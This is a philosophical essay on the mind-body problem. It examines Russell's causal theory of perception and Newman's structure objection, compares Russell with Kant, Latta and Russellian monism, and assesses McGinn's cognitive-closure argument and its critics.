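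Russell's argument does not depend on his unusual use of the word "see". An obvious objection is that, in ordinary English, the physiologist sees the patient's brain, and the event in his own brain is how he does it. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, suspects that a worry of this kind put off the American philosopher Ernest Nagel. But Russell says that whether we first know outside objects or our own percepts is largely a verbal question, and that what matters is how *accurately* we know the objects. The brain looks greyish and wrinkled to the physiologist because of an event in the physiologist, and we can't assume that the brain resembles that event.

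### Perceptual space and physical space

Few people readily agree that a distant star, as they see it, is inside their head. Russell thinks they resist because they confuse the private space of each person's experience, which he calls perceptual space, with the public space of physics. We infer physical space, which nobody perceives, from the order in which events affect one another.

In my perceptual space, the table I see is outside the head I see or feel. In physical space, my percepts of the table and of my head are both in my head, because their immediate causes and effects are there. My whole visible world, including the stars, occupies a tiny region of physical space. A surgeon who opened my skull would not find a little table, just as someone who cut up a gramophone record would not find a little orchestra.

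Russell complained in 1950 that he had horrified all the philosophers by saying that their thoughts were in their heads, and that they had assured him they had no thoughts there. He meant that a thought is one of a group of events that occur together, and that physicists count this group as a region of the brain.

Descartes could still reply that the chain of physical causes ends in the brain and that something with no position happens next. The appeal to continuity persuades only people who already think that a percept must be somewhere in physical space. Russell can object that Descartes's view makes perception a miracle, because a string of physical events is followed, for no physical reason, by something quite different in kind. That is a fair point about plausibility but not a proof, and in 1950 Russell called his own theory "simple and unifying though not demonstrable".

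### What the physiologist can learn

The physiologist does learn something about the patient's brain, and Russell tries to specify what by comparing a percept to a record of a sound. Written words correspond one by one to spoken words, and their order on the page corresponds to the order of the words in time, but the tone of voice is lost. A gramophone record preserves more. Both records are accurate because their parts, and the relations among those parts, correspond to those of the speech, so a groove can represent a loud sound without being loud itself.

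Philosophers call this pattern of relations structure, and they contrast it with intrinsic nature, which is what the related things are like in themselves. Russell thinks we can learn about the structure of a percept's cause from the percept because of the maxim "same cause, same effect". If I see red and blue side by side, something different must be going on in the two directions, since identical causes would have had identical effects. But different causes can have the same effect, as when pure water and water full of bacilli look just the same. A percept therefore preserves only part of the structure of its cause.

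Microscopes and other instruments reveal much that the eye misses, but all they add is more structure. On Russell's account, physicists describe events by their positions, their order, and the equations that link them. He says that physics is mathematical because we know so little about the physical world. He thinks we know even an atom only through its changes, since it affects nothing around it while it stays in one state. He compares the physicist to a ticket collector who knows nothing about the townspeople who stay at home.

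Suppose the physiologist looks at the patient's brain while the patient is thinking about lunch. He sees grey tissue, or perhaps a trace on a screen, which is nothing like a thought about lunch. He concludes that the patient's head contains a physical process, which he can observe, and that the patient also has a mental one, which he can't. Russell calls this a complete mistake. The physiologist has compared the patient's thought with his own percept of grey tissue, and has found only that one man's experience differs from another's. He has not compared the thought with what is happening in the patient's brain, because he knows only the structure of that process, and for all he can tell the process is the thought.

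The physiologist has no evidence that it is the thought either. If the brain is alive, Russell says, he has reason to believe that a mind goes with it, because the patient can talk and behaves much as the physiologist does. If the brain is dead, he has no evidence one way or the other.

### How some brain events could be experiences

Russell thinks sensations are the one place where we get beyond structure. Suppose light from a small lamp reaches my eye. I can describe the light wave and the process in the nerve only by their mathematics. But the last event in the chain is my seeing the lamp, and I know what that is like. Russell writes that we know nothing of the intrinsic quality of physical events "except when they happen to be sensations".

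Russell proposes that the sensation is itself one of the events in the brain. If so, I know through introspection what that event is like, and a physiologist could learn its position and causes. He concludes that I know the qualities of some events in my brain, which is exactly the kind of knowledge people ordinarily think they have of the outside world. This reverses the usual view that the scientist knows the brain best and its owner knows almost nothing about it.

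By 1950 Russell attributed the difference between mind and brain to how we group events. He compared this to a post office directory that lists the same people both alphabetically and by address. A physicist traces a visual sensation back to the eye, the light and some distant object, while a psychologist traces what follows from it. If you see a telegram saying that you are ruined, for example, fears and regrets will follow in a psychological order, and it may be some time before there is a physical effect such as tearing your hair. One event can belong to both the physical and the psychological group.

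On this view, there is nothing odd about the way mind and body affect each other. A punch on the nose causes a pain, and the pain causes a movement of the fist, all in one causal series. The dentist who followed the nerve from the bad tooth into the brain found nothing that looked like an ache. He should not have expected to, because he was observing how the ache, or events close to it, affected his own eyes.

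Russell said in favour of this theory that "it removes a mystery". I think he claims too much, but he does remove an important source of the puzzlement. People were puzzled partly because they thought they knew what brain events are like in themselves and could see that pains are different. If Russell is right, they never knew what brain events are like in themselves. But even if a brain event could be a pain, it doesn't follow that any is. To argue that some are, Russell relies on the position of percepts in the causal chain and on the simplicity of having one set of events instead of two.

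He also doesn't explain, and we still don't know, why one group of brain events is an ache while another is the smell of bacon, or why many brain events seem to form no part of anyone's experience. Russell partly acknowledges the second problem when he corrects himself and says that the events of a mind may be only some of the events of its brain. Critics have seen another problem for anyone who says that the patch of blue I see is an event in my brain, because the patch looks smooth although my brain consists of separate cells.

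### Newman's objection

In his 1927 books Russell often wrote as if we know *only* the structure of things outside our experience. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had helped him with two chapters of *The Analysis of Matter*, saw that this could not be right. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. In his example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between every two who know each other. The diagram then has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted.

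To see the problem, take four objects at random, say a teapot, a shoe, a candle and the moon. Suppose somebody tells me that they form a ring, in which each is related to exactly two of the others. This sounds like news about the four objects. But I can produce such a relation by listing pairs:

- teapot and shoe
- shoe and candle
- candle and moon
- moon and teapot

Let "R" stand for the relation that holds between the members of these pairs and no others. The objects now form a ring with respect to R. To make a star instead, in which the teapot is linked to each of the others and there are no other links, I can list the three pairs that include the teapot and call that relation S. Four points allow six possible links and, ignoring which point is which, eleven patterns. Any four objects can fit all eleven, whatever they are like, and fail to fit a pattern only if it has a different number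 of points, such as five.

The same holds for any number of objects. So if all we can say about physical events is that *some* relation or other gives them structure W, we are saying only that there are enough of them. *Is Structure Not Enough* points out that the rest follows from logic, and nobody should be able to find out what the world is like by logic alone. Newman's point also applies to the physiologist. If he knows only the bare structure of the patient's brain, everything he knows about it would be equally true of a sack containing the right number of marbles.

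A natural objection is that R is a cheat, since only my list connects a shoe to a candle. Newman lets his opponent exclude such "fictitious" relations, which we can define only by listing the pairs, and easily finds another relation that works. Suppose we have labelled one of four events with a Roman letter and the other three with Greek letters. The relation "labelled from different alphabets" is not a mere list, and it connects the first event to each of the other three, forming a star. His opponent then has to say that the relation must be an *important* one. But we know only which events these relations connect, so we cannot rank them. Newman thinks it absurd to treat importance as one of the basic qualities of the world.

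His own remedy was to admit that we know one relation directly. If we understand from experience what it is for two events to be next to each other in space and time, then we can say that unperceived events have structure W *with respect to that relation*, and this is a substantial claim that could be false. He warned that we get the idea of nearness from our percepts and have to stretch it to cover the inside of an atom. He also warned that if we can know one non-structural thing about unperceived events, somebody will ask why we can't know others.

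### Russell's reply to Newman

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928, in a letter printed in Landini's *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018). He said Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that Russell's statements about structure were either false or trivial, and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He added that he had never really meant that we know *nothing* except structure. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time and can overlap. Overlap is a relation we can perceive among our own percepts. He had taken this so much for granted that he failed to notice he appeared to deny it.

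Russell never published a reply to Newman. According to Grattan-Guinness, he seems largely to have forgotten the matter, and in 1944 he expressed surprise that anyone should question his causal theory of perception. But he did change what he said. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), without naming Newman, he wrote that the relation ordering space-time must come from experience, because otherwise the claim that space-time has a certain geometry has no real content. He suggested compresence, the relation between two things a person experiences at once, such as a sound and a smell, or contiguity, as we know it from sight and touch.

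Landini argues that Russell conceded less in the letter than it seems. Russell wrote that learning the number of events would not be quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini thinks he must have meant "not finite", because he had in mind a special kind of ordering, in which the number of things determines the structure if it is finite but not if it is infinite. The signed letter has no sign of a missing "not", and the sentence makes sense without one, since it would be quite a discovery that the universe contains some definite finite number of events. Still, Landini is right that Russell kept his general view. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* reaches a similar verdict with a different argument, that Russell could already escape the objection because he held that we perceive some relations.

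The repair seems to me to work, and it doesn't weaken the argument about the physiologist. We can know that two events in the patient's brain are neighbours, and what being neighbours amounts to, without knowing whether either of them hurts. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) presents Newman's objection as a threat to every causal theory of perception, not just Russell's. If that is correct, many causal theorists who have no interest in structure also need a similar repair.

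### Russell compared with Kant

Russell and Kant explain the puzzle in much the same way. Kant says we are baffled by how matter could produce thought because we treat the appearance of matter as a thing that exists by itself. Russell says we take our percepts to be the physical world and then find that they are not other people's thoughts. Both conclude that we have no right to say what underlies the visible brain is unlike a mind.

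Kant and Russell disagree about introspection. For Kant, inner sense gives us only appearances, so the patient knows no more than the dentist about what the ache is in itself. For Russell, the patient knows the ache as it is. Physicists say that a table is really a swarm of electrons, he argues, and perhaps a dream is really a set of movements in the brain. But the table and the dream still seem to us as they do, and how they seem is our only evidence of what they really are, so if we are wrong about how they seem, we are doubly wrong about what they are.

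Kant could accept that things really seem some way to us and still deny that this tells us about the mind in itself. He thought our states seem to follow one another in time because that is how inner sense presents them. Russell's argument does not refute this, but it puts the burden of proof on Kant. Kant needs his doctrine of time to show that the throbbing of a tooth is also an appearance, and few readers now accept that doctrine.

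Kant and Russell also differ about space. Kant held that we contribute space, so even the raindrops and brain cells that physics describes are appearances. Russell held that we contribute perceptual space but that physical space belongs to the world. He also assumed from the start that physics is broadly true, so he took his chain of light, eye and nerve to consist of real events. Kant would have to regard the whole chain as part of how things appear to us. A Kantian would therefore object that Russell treats the last of a series of appearances as real.

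Russell had attacked things in themselves in 1919, in an introductory book on the philosophy of mathematics. Some philosophers say that phenomena are subjective, that things in themselves cause them, and that differences among the phenomena correspond to differences among the things. If this is so, Russell argued, the things in themselves must form a world with the same structure as the world of phenomena. If one world has three dimensions, so does the other, and any statement that we can communicate is true of both or of neither. The two worlds would differ only in some individual essence that cannot be put into words and is irrelevant to science. Russell sympathised with philosophers who want reality to be very different from appearance, but he thought they had failed to show that it is.

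Kant does not fit this description very well, since he never says that differences among appearances match differences among things in themselves. Without that claim, he cannot explain why I see red here and blue there. If he accepts it, he admits that we know something about things in themselves, though perhaps less than Russell supposed. Newman points out that a system can have the structure of a sphere without being in any space, because structure is purely logical. So Kant could allow that things in themselves have a three-dimensional *structure* and still deny that they are in space. By Newman's argument, he would then have conceded little more than their number. Russell's repair goes further, because it extends a relation of nearness in space and time to things we never perceive, which Kant says we may not do.

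Kant and Russell differ on what stays hidden from us. For Kant, it is the transcendental object, which lies behind inner and outer appearances alike and of which we have no concept. Russell thinks that once we have described the events that spread out from a centre, we don't need an unknowable cause in the middle. In his view, we just don't know what most of those events are like in themselves. Kant wrote that nobody could ever fill the gap in our knowledge, but Russell wrote in 1927 that the gap between mind and matter "has been filled in".

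### Latta: experience as the brain event in itself

In *A Noumenal Analysis of Consciousness*, Robert L. Latta uses Kant's terms to state a view close to Russell's. He proposes that an experience is related to its neural correlate, the brain activity that goes with it, as noumenon to phenomenon. On his view, the experience is the brain activity as it is in itself, and the firing a neurologist sees is that same activity as it appears to someone else.

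Suppose a woman smells a rose while a neurologist watches the resulting burst of firing in her brain on a screen. The neurologist sees the firing, and she experiences the smell. According to Latta, the neurologist's visual system is processing something that in itself is the fragrance of a rose. Latta acknowledges that this sounds preposterous, but replies that she smelled a rose, whereas the neurologist looked at what happened in her brain. If a second neurologist looked at the first one's brain, the first one's *sight* of the firing would also appear to him as firing.

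Latta asks how we can know what a pain is like in itself when we can't know this about anything else. He answers that sensations are the medium of consciousness, and compares them to an artist's paints. An artist has to paint a picture to show you what a harbour looks like, but can show you the paints themselves by holding out the palette.

The account also explains why nobody can work out an experience from the brain activity, or the brain activity from the experience. Someone who wanted to learn from a scan what Hong Kong smells like would be trying to work out an odour from the sight of neurons firing. With practice, he might learn which experience goes with which burst of firing, but he would learn what a new experience is like only by producing the same activity in his own brain. Latta adds that anyone whose brain lacked the right parts would need a new lobe attached. Likewise, the woman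 could study the fragrance for years and learn nothing about neurons, because the fragrance is not an appearance of them.

Latta's main argument is less secure. He reasons that the firing occurs for her but does not appear to her, so it must occur for her as it is. But he defines an appearance as something that comes through sense perception. Kant believed that a person's own states also appear to inner sense, and Latta's definition excludes this without argument. Latta also says that his account needs only two things, the experience and its appearance to others, whereas his opponent needs a third that lies behind both. Other things being equal, this is a good reason to prefer his view to Kant's, but it cannot show that Kant's third thing does not exist.

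### Russellian monism and what stays unknown

Several later philosophers have built on Russell's idea that physics describes the structure of the world and experience gives us a sample of what has that structure. People usually call the resulting view Russellian monism. It is a monism because, according to it, the world contains one basic kind of stuff. The American philosopher of science Grover Maxwell revived it in the 1970s. He held that scientists identify brain events by their place in a causal network, and that this leaves open whether some of those events are pains and thoughts.

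Galen Strawson thinks the view is materialism, properly understood. Strawson (2021), in *Oh you materialist!*, defines materialism as the claim that everything in the universe is wholly physical, and he counts experiences among those things. By "physical" he means whatever physics deals with. Since physics does not describe the intrinsic nature of this stuff, he says, it gives us no reason to deny that experience is physical. He cannot stand materialists who say that experience does not exist, a view he calls the silliest, or equal silliest, that any human being has ever held.

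One might object that Strawson has left the word "physical" with no meaning, so that he claims only that there is one kind of stuff. He replies "If you say so" and adds that we do know the stuff has causes and effects and a structure in space and time. That answer seems adequate to me, though it means his materialism excludes much less than most people expect. In a 1964 interview that Strawson cites, Russell said he would call himself a materialist if the label had not become ambiguous.

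Strawson also goes beyond Russell, who said only that we have no reason to suppose that other physical events are totally unlike sensations. Strawson thinks the most natural guess is that all physical stuff involves experience of some kind, a view known as panpsychism. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher who argues against ordinary materialism, takes Russellian monism seriously as an alternative. He distinguishes its panpsychist version from a more cautious one, panprotopsychism, in which the intrinsic properties of particles are not experiences but add up to experiences when the particles are arranged in the right way.

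Panpsychists have to explain how the tiny experiences of billions of particles could make up one person's headache. Chalmers and others call this the combination problem. It resembles the Achilles argument about the soul, to which Kant replied that we can't rule out many things producing one thought together. His reply helps panpsychists somewhat, but it doesn't explain how the particles' experiences combine. Panprotopsychists have the further problem that nobody has ever observed the properties they believe in. Physicists don't describe these properties, and introspection doesn't reveal them because they aren't experiences. If such properties link a brain to its experiences, then neither perception nor introspection reveals the link.

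Russell's own version avoids this conclusion because he takes the pain and the brain event to be one event, which the patient feels and the physiologist locates, so there is no link between them to discover. He does think we shall never know the intrinsic nature of the rest of matter, such as what events are like in the enamel of a tooth or the middle of the sun, where as far as we know nobody has any experiences. He remarks that nobody can discover how an unobserved place looks, because anyone who went there to check would be observing it. But his view gives no reason to think that the pain, or its connection with the patient's brain, is unknowable in the same way.

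## McGinn, 1989: a brain property that neither route can reach

Russell believed in 1927 that he had filled the gap between mind and matter. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, the British philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) treats the gap as still open and argues that human beings are not equipped to close it. He asks how "technicolour phenomenology" can arise from "soggy grey matter", and why the brain gives rise to experiences when the kidneys do not. He is sure that some natural property of the brain is responsible, but he thinks we can never form a concept of it. Our concepts of mind and brain come from introspection and perception, and he thinks neither can give us a concept of this property.

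Parts of this argument are old. In 1714 Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if in a mill. Like the dentist who follows a nerve into the brain, the visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that no machine could perceive. In 1872 Emil du Bois-Reymond, a Berlin physiologist known for his work on electricity in nerves, told a congress of German scientists that even complete knowledge of the matter in the brain would leave the simplest feeling unexplained. He said that scientists could answer ordinary riddles with *ignoramus* (we do not know), but should answer this one with *ignorabimus* (we shall not know).

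In his 2025 blog post *The Deep Problem of Consciousness*, McGinn admits that in 1989 he knew nothing of the Victorians who had held this view. In 1888, one of them, the psychiatrist Charles Mercier, reported that most authorities thought we "never shall and never can know" what links conscious states to brain states. McGinn blames Watson's behaviourism for making later philosophers forget them. His 1989 paper opens with a Victorian comparison between consciousness and the djinn that appears when Aladdin rubs his lamp, though he credits it to the biologist Julian Huxley instead of Julian's grandfather Thomas. He added a detailed argument to this tradition, based on the way we form concepts.

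### Cognitive closure

McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. A mind can be closed to a theory in the same way. Monkeys presumably can never acquire the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. Human minds are also products of biology, and McGinn thinks it would be remarkable if they could grasp everything there is.

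McGinn imagines a mind that works as David Hume thought ours do, so that all its ideas are copies of what it has sensed. This mind could not form the concept of a molecule. It might notice that a gas in a sealed jar presses harder on the walls when heated, but it could never explain why. The gas would seem uncanny to it, although there is nothing uncanny about gas. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness.

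Closure can be relative or absolute. Armadillos cannot do arithmetic but we can, so arithmetic is closed only relative to minds like theirs. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn leaves open which kind of closure applies to the mind-body problem, though he says he would not be surprised if it were absolute. Bigger brains would not help our descendants as long as they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the problem easy. McGinn suggests that God's mind may be like this.

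McGinn calls the missing property "noumenal" for us, a term he takes from Kant but uses differently. Kant applied it to anything considered in itself, including stones and souls. McGinn uses it relative to a kind of mind, so electrons can be noumenal for monkeys but not for physicists. The missing property is one of many that a brain has, and neuroscientists can still discover others. Kant would have counted any property that belongs in a scientific theory as an appearance. He would also have asked how McGinn can be so sure that the hidden property is natural when we have no concept of it.

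### The argument

McGinn's reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Conscious states depend on the brain, and some natural property of the brain, P, accounts for this. A theory that referred to P would fully explain the dependence.
2. We could get to P only by studying consciousness through introspection or by studying the brain through perception.
3. Through introspection we find conscious states but never their dependence on the brain, so we cannot find P that way.
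4. Through perception we find only spatial properties, and no spatial property would make it intelligible that a brain is conscious. So we cannot perceive P.
5. When we infer hidden properties from what we perceive in the brain, we bring in only what helps to explain physical facts. We do not need P for that, so we shall never infer it.
6. We are therefore cognitively closed to P.
7. P is still a natural property, with nothing miraculous about it. The air of miracle comes from us.

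McGinn thinks this leaves the scientific problem beyond us but removes the philosophical one, so he answers the question in his paper's title "No and Yes".

### Whether there has to be a property P

The opening premise excludes some serious positions. One is that the correlations between brain states and experiences are basic facts that have no further explanation. McGinn says that accepting this would be too much like accepting miracles. He compares consciousness with life, which must have come from lifeless matter by some natural process, whether or not we can find out what it was.

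But explanations stop somewhere, and we don't call the most basic laws of physics miracles. David Chalmers has proposed that some basic laws connect physical processes with experience. McGinn's best answer is probably that such laws would be strange, since the basic laws we know govern simple things, while Chalmers's might have to govern particular arrangements of billions of nerve cells.

Russell would object for a different reason. If the ache is an event in the sufferer's brain, there are not two things for P to connect. McGinn assumes that brain states *cause* conscious states, and compares the link with the one between the liver and bile. He mentions panpsychism only to call it extravagant, and does not discuss Russell's proposal. But Russell did not explain why only some brain events seem to be experiences, and whatever makes that difference could reasonably be called P.

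### What introspection leaves out, and Nagel's bat

Few philosophers think introspection alone will reveal how an ache depends on the brain. McGinn adds that we can't find the answer by analysing the concepts introspection gives us. Some functionalists think we can, because they hold that the concept of pain just is the concept of a state with certain causes and effects, such as injury and wincing. On their view, P is this causal role, and anyone could discover it by reflection. McGinn replies that if they are right, it is amazing that anybody ever felt there was a problem.

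McGinn also builds an argument on an example from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel says that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Many bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes, which is unlike any sense we have. I can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in my mouth, but that tells me at most what it would be like for *me* to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought our own experience does not give us the materials to imagine it.

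McGinn asks us to suppose somebody has the theory that explains how a bat's brain produces these experiences. To understand it, we would have to grasp every concept in it, including the concept of the experiences. We can form that concept only if we have such experiences, and we can't have them. So we cannot understand the theory, and even if we solved the mind-body problem for ourselves, we could not solve it for bats or Martians.

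The philosopher Robert Kirk complained that this sets an impossible test, because no theory could give people concepts of experiences they have never had. Erhan Demircioğlu defends McGinn in *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*. McGinn says that we cannot *understand* a theory without grasping its concepts, not that a satisfactory theory must teach us what it is like to be a bat. A theory might be entirely satisfactory and still be beyond our understanding.

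That seems the right way to read McGinn, but the argument only works if "understand" means "fully understand". A woman blind from birth can master the physiology of colour vision and explain why some people confuse red with green, though she lacks a concept that sighted vision scientists have. As Demircioğlu notes, the argument does not apply to human experiences, because we have concepts of those. McGinn's conclusion about our own case must therefore rest on the claim that introspection and perception both fail.

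### Whether P could be in plain sight

McGinn points out that if you stare into a living brain, you will see its shape, colour and texture but not what its owner is experiencing. He asks readers to imagine any perceptible property of the brain that would take away the feeling of mystery. He thinks they will find this no easier than imagining a perceptible property of a rock that would make it obvious that the rock was conscious. He explains this by agreeing with Kant that space is the form of outer sense. We perceive things laid out in space, and consciousness does not seem to be made up of smaller spatial processes.

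David de Léon (1995), in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*, admits that he can't imagine such a property either, but says this isn't a strong enough reason to think it impossible. He also points out that McGinn conflates grasping the property P with knowing the theory that explains how P gives rise to consciousness. We might know P without knowing how it produces consciousness, or even that it is the property we are looking for.

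The history of genetics shows why this objection is serious. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues in New York reported evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits in bacteria. Many biologists doubted it, partly because DNA seemed too repetitive a molecule to do this, and nobody could see how it worked until James Watson and Francis Crick described its structure in 1953. DNA would have failed a test that asked biologists in 1940 to imagine a chemical that would make heredity intelligible. McGinn applies the same test to properties of the brain, and concludes that any property that leaves us baffled is not P.

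McGinn's trust in our bafflement here is odd, because elsewhere in the paper he warns that our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what things are really like. If he is right about that, P might be an ordinary spatial property that only seems to us unable to explain consciousness.

Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, sees a worse problem if McGinn means that P really is non-spatial. McGinn rejects Descartes's dualism as supernatural. But according to Demircioğlu, dualism is supernatural because it claims that nothing spatial could account for the mind, and on this reading McGinn makes the same claim. It is also hard to see how a non-spatial property could have enough in common with the rest of the brain to be part of an ordinary scientific explanation. If P only *seems* non-spatial to us, these problems disappear, but then McGinn has no argument that we can't perceive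 it.

Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, replies that McGinn's claims do not conflict. The most promising defence of McGinn distinguishes space as we perceive it from space as it really is. P could then belong to real space but not to perceived space. McGinn later argued that consciousness shows our conception of space to be inadequate. The distinction would keep P natural, but it would add a second thing that we cannot understand.

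### What we could infer

McGinn agrees that we can have a concept of something without perceiving it. Chemists talked about molecules before anyone could see them. He thinks we form such concepts by extending what we observe, so we arrive at the idea of a molecule by thinking of familiar objects on a much smaller scale. He calls this a principle of homogeneity. Extending what we see in the brain would give us more things of the same kind, such as smaller cells or faster signals, which would leave us as puzzled as before.

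Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, answers that physicists and chemists did not form the concepts of energy, spin and valence by analogy with things in space. An electron's spin, for example, is not the turning of a tiny ball, and nothing we can see behaves like it. Physicists get one of only two values whichever direction they measure it along, and in theory the electron has to go through two full turns, not one, to return to its original state.

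McGinn has another reason, which her examples do not affect. He says that even without the requirement of resemblance, we bring in a hidden property only to explain the data we have. Data about the brain are physical, and he thinks everything physical has a purely physical explanation. So we will never need to mention consciousness, or whatever explains it, to explain these data. Physicists did bring in spin to explain physical data, including the way some spectral lines split.

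But scientists can begin with data about experiences as well as data about the brain. A patient can say when the ache starts and stops while a machine records what happens in the brain, and the two records together show a correlation between experiences and brain activity. McGinn himself relies on such correlations, since he says that some theory must account for the ones "we observe". Anyone who tries to explain them is working from data that include experiences. De Léon makes a related suggestion, that we might base theoretical concepts on introspection as well as perception.

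Scientists have reasoned from two sets of data at once before. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated how fast waves would travel according to his theory of electricity and magnetism, found that the answer matched the measured speed of light, and concluded that light was such a wave. He could not have reached this conclusion from magnetism or optics alone. McGinn could reply that light and magnetism both occupy space, so Maxwell was connecting things that already had something in common. In a footnote McGinn also says that we can't link mind and brain by applying concepts from one side to items on the other. That may well be true of the concepts we have now, but he offers no argument that people who reason from both sides together could never form a new one, and this is the largest weakness in his case.

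McGinn's list of routes is also incomplete by his own account, since he allows that our mathematical concepts do not seem tied to either introspection or perception. He mentions them to show what a mind that could solve the problem might be like, and he supposes that it would have to form *all* its concepts this way, though it is not clear why. Physicists describe two electrons with a function on a six-dimensional space, which nobody perceives, and test the description by experiment. Pérez mentions Chalmers's attempt to base both physical processes and experience on information, a more abstract notion than either. McGinn could rightly object that we cannot learn about brains from mathematics alone, but the same is true of electrons.

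Even if somebody found such a theory, and it correctly predicted which experience goes with any pattern of brain activity, people might still feel that they did not see why. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think McGinn needs the strong claim that our minds cannot even represent the right answer. Showing that an answer would never feel natural to us does not establish this. Quantum mechanics, for example, feels unnatural to many of the physicists who use it.

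### Whether a problem we can state must have an answer we can grasp

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed McGinn's collected papers on consciousness with near contempt in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991). He accepts that some things may be forever beyond human understanding, but he is not persuaded by McGinn's example of a monkey that cannot grasp the concept of an electron. The monkey cannot understand the question either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Dennett argues that we do understand the questions about consciousness, as McGinn's own book shows. He says McGinn should produce an actual creature that can definitely understand a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

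McGinn's Humean mind fits this description, but it is hypothetical. He also mentions children, who often recognise a problem before they can understand the solution, but their closure is only temporary because they grow up.

Dennett adds that people do not think with their brains alone. Hardly anyone could do long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper, and language also extends what we can conceive. He objects that McGinn works out the limits of our minds without looking at what people have done with these aids. In another chapter of the book, McGinn says that an explanation of consciousness would need a level of description that is neither that of experience nor that of physical hardware. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already have one, the level at which we describe a computer's software.

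McGinn had considered whether computation could explain consciousness. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the idea that thinking is computation, quotes McGinn as saying that how computations in the brain could give rise to consciousness is as much a mystery as how mere matter could. Fodor thinks computation shows how a physical thing could be rational, but he agrees that it makes the connection between rationality and consciousness harder to see. Dennett therefore cannot simply point to software as the missing level.

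The philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned the point about the monkey into a more general objection. He allows that we may never find the solution to a problem we understand, and that there may be problems we do not understand. But he thinks that if we understand a problem, we must in principle be able to understand its solution. If he is right, either we do not really understand the mind-body problem or we could understand the answer if somebody told us.

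In *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, Demircioğlu answers Dennett and Kriegel together by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. He argues that their objection does not apply to an analogy with animals whose closure is non-linguistic. This is fair because McGinn uses the monkey only to show that a mind can have limits, which does not depend on whether monkeys ask questions. In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, he also rejects Kriegel's direct argument against McGinn.

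There is good reason to reject it. Someone who understands a problem must have some idea of what a solution would have to do. I know, for instance, that P would have to explain why this brain activity goes with an ache and not a tickle, but it doesn't follow that I could form a concept of whatever does so. The Humean mind knows that it needs an explanation for the pressure of a heated gas, but it cannot think about the molecules that explain it.

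McGinn could also accept Kriegel's principle and say that we only half understand the problem. He remarks in a footnote to the 1989 paper that our sense of the problem exceeds our ability to state it, and that if we fully knew the natures of brain and consciousness we would already have solved it. More recently, in *Interrogative Closure*, he has denied that every question is either one we can clearly ask or one we clearly can't. But the less clearly we understand the question, the weaker our grounds for saying that no spatial property, and nothing we could infer, would answer it.

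### Whether the mystery goes away

McGinn promises that his view will relieve philosophers even though it leaves them ignorant of the explanation. In his account, people become dualists, or deny that consciousness exists, because they think they would otherwise have to believe in a miracle. Knowing that a natural explanation exists removes that worry. His view also implies that we should not trust our impression that any brain state could occur without its experience, because we do not know the property that would settle the matter.

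A review of McGinn's 2004 book *Consciousness and Its Objects* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews expresses doubt that this works. If we can never have the missing facts, it argues, we may as well assess the arguments for dualism as if we had all the facts, and we will be drawn to the same unsatisfactory theories. This is too pessimistic, because people who know they lack a crucial fact should be less confident in any argument that depends on it. But the comfort McGinn offers rests entirely on his premise that P exists and is natural. A dualist who is told that the explanation is natural but that we can never know it has little reason to be persuaded.

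### McGinn's view since 2024

McGinn has not softened his position. Owen Flanagan, an American philosopher who rejects it, named its supporters "mysterians", and McGinn has come to accept the word, though he also calls his view transcendental naturalism. Robert Lawrence Kuhn's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, collects his recent arguments. In 2024 he urged philosophers to think about axons and dendrites, the threads through which nerve cells send and receive signals, instead of talking vaguely about "the brain". He sees no resemblance between an axon and the experience of red, but insists that some theory must connect them.

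In 2025 McGinn argued that consciousness is an easy problem if we judge by how complicated consciousness itself is. Pain and sight appeared early in the history of life and do not need an especially complex brain, whereas language came late and only to humans, though we happen to understand language better. He had made much the same point in 1989, when he imagined that the manual God used to make the animals had its chapter on consciousness near the beginning. The evidence is weak, because a thing can appear early without being simple. Photosynthesis is far older than any animal, and its chemistry is extremely intricate.

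McGinn now treats closure as a law of biology. *Cognitive Closure Generalized* lists limits on perception, memory, attention, logic and much else, and suggests that evolution gives animals only the knowledge they need because more would take too many resources. This makes it plausible that we have limits, but it doesn't show that consciousness lies beyond them, since people have also found out about quasars and prime numbers, which did nothing for our ancestors' survival. McGinn concedes that some useless knowledge is a by-product of useful faculties, and that we have to consider each case separately.

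McGinn (2026), in *Mysterian News*, predicts that his position will be orthodox within twenty to fifty years. Replying to a reader's comment there, he says he would not rule out AI solving the mind-body problem, because it lacks the biases of creatures with senses like ours. He adds that we might not be able to understand the solution. This fits his idea that closure is relative to a kind of mind. But an AI that learned its concepts of pain and brains from human writing might not escape those biases.

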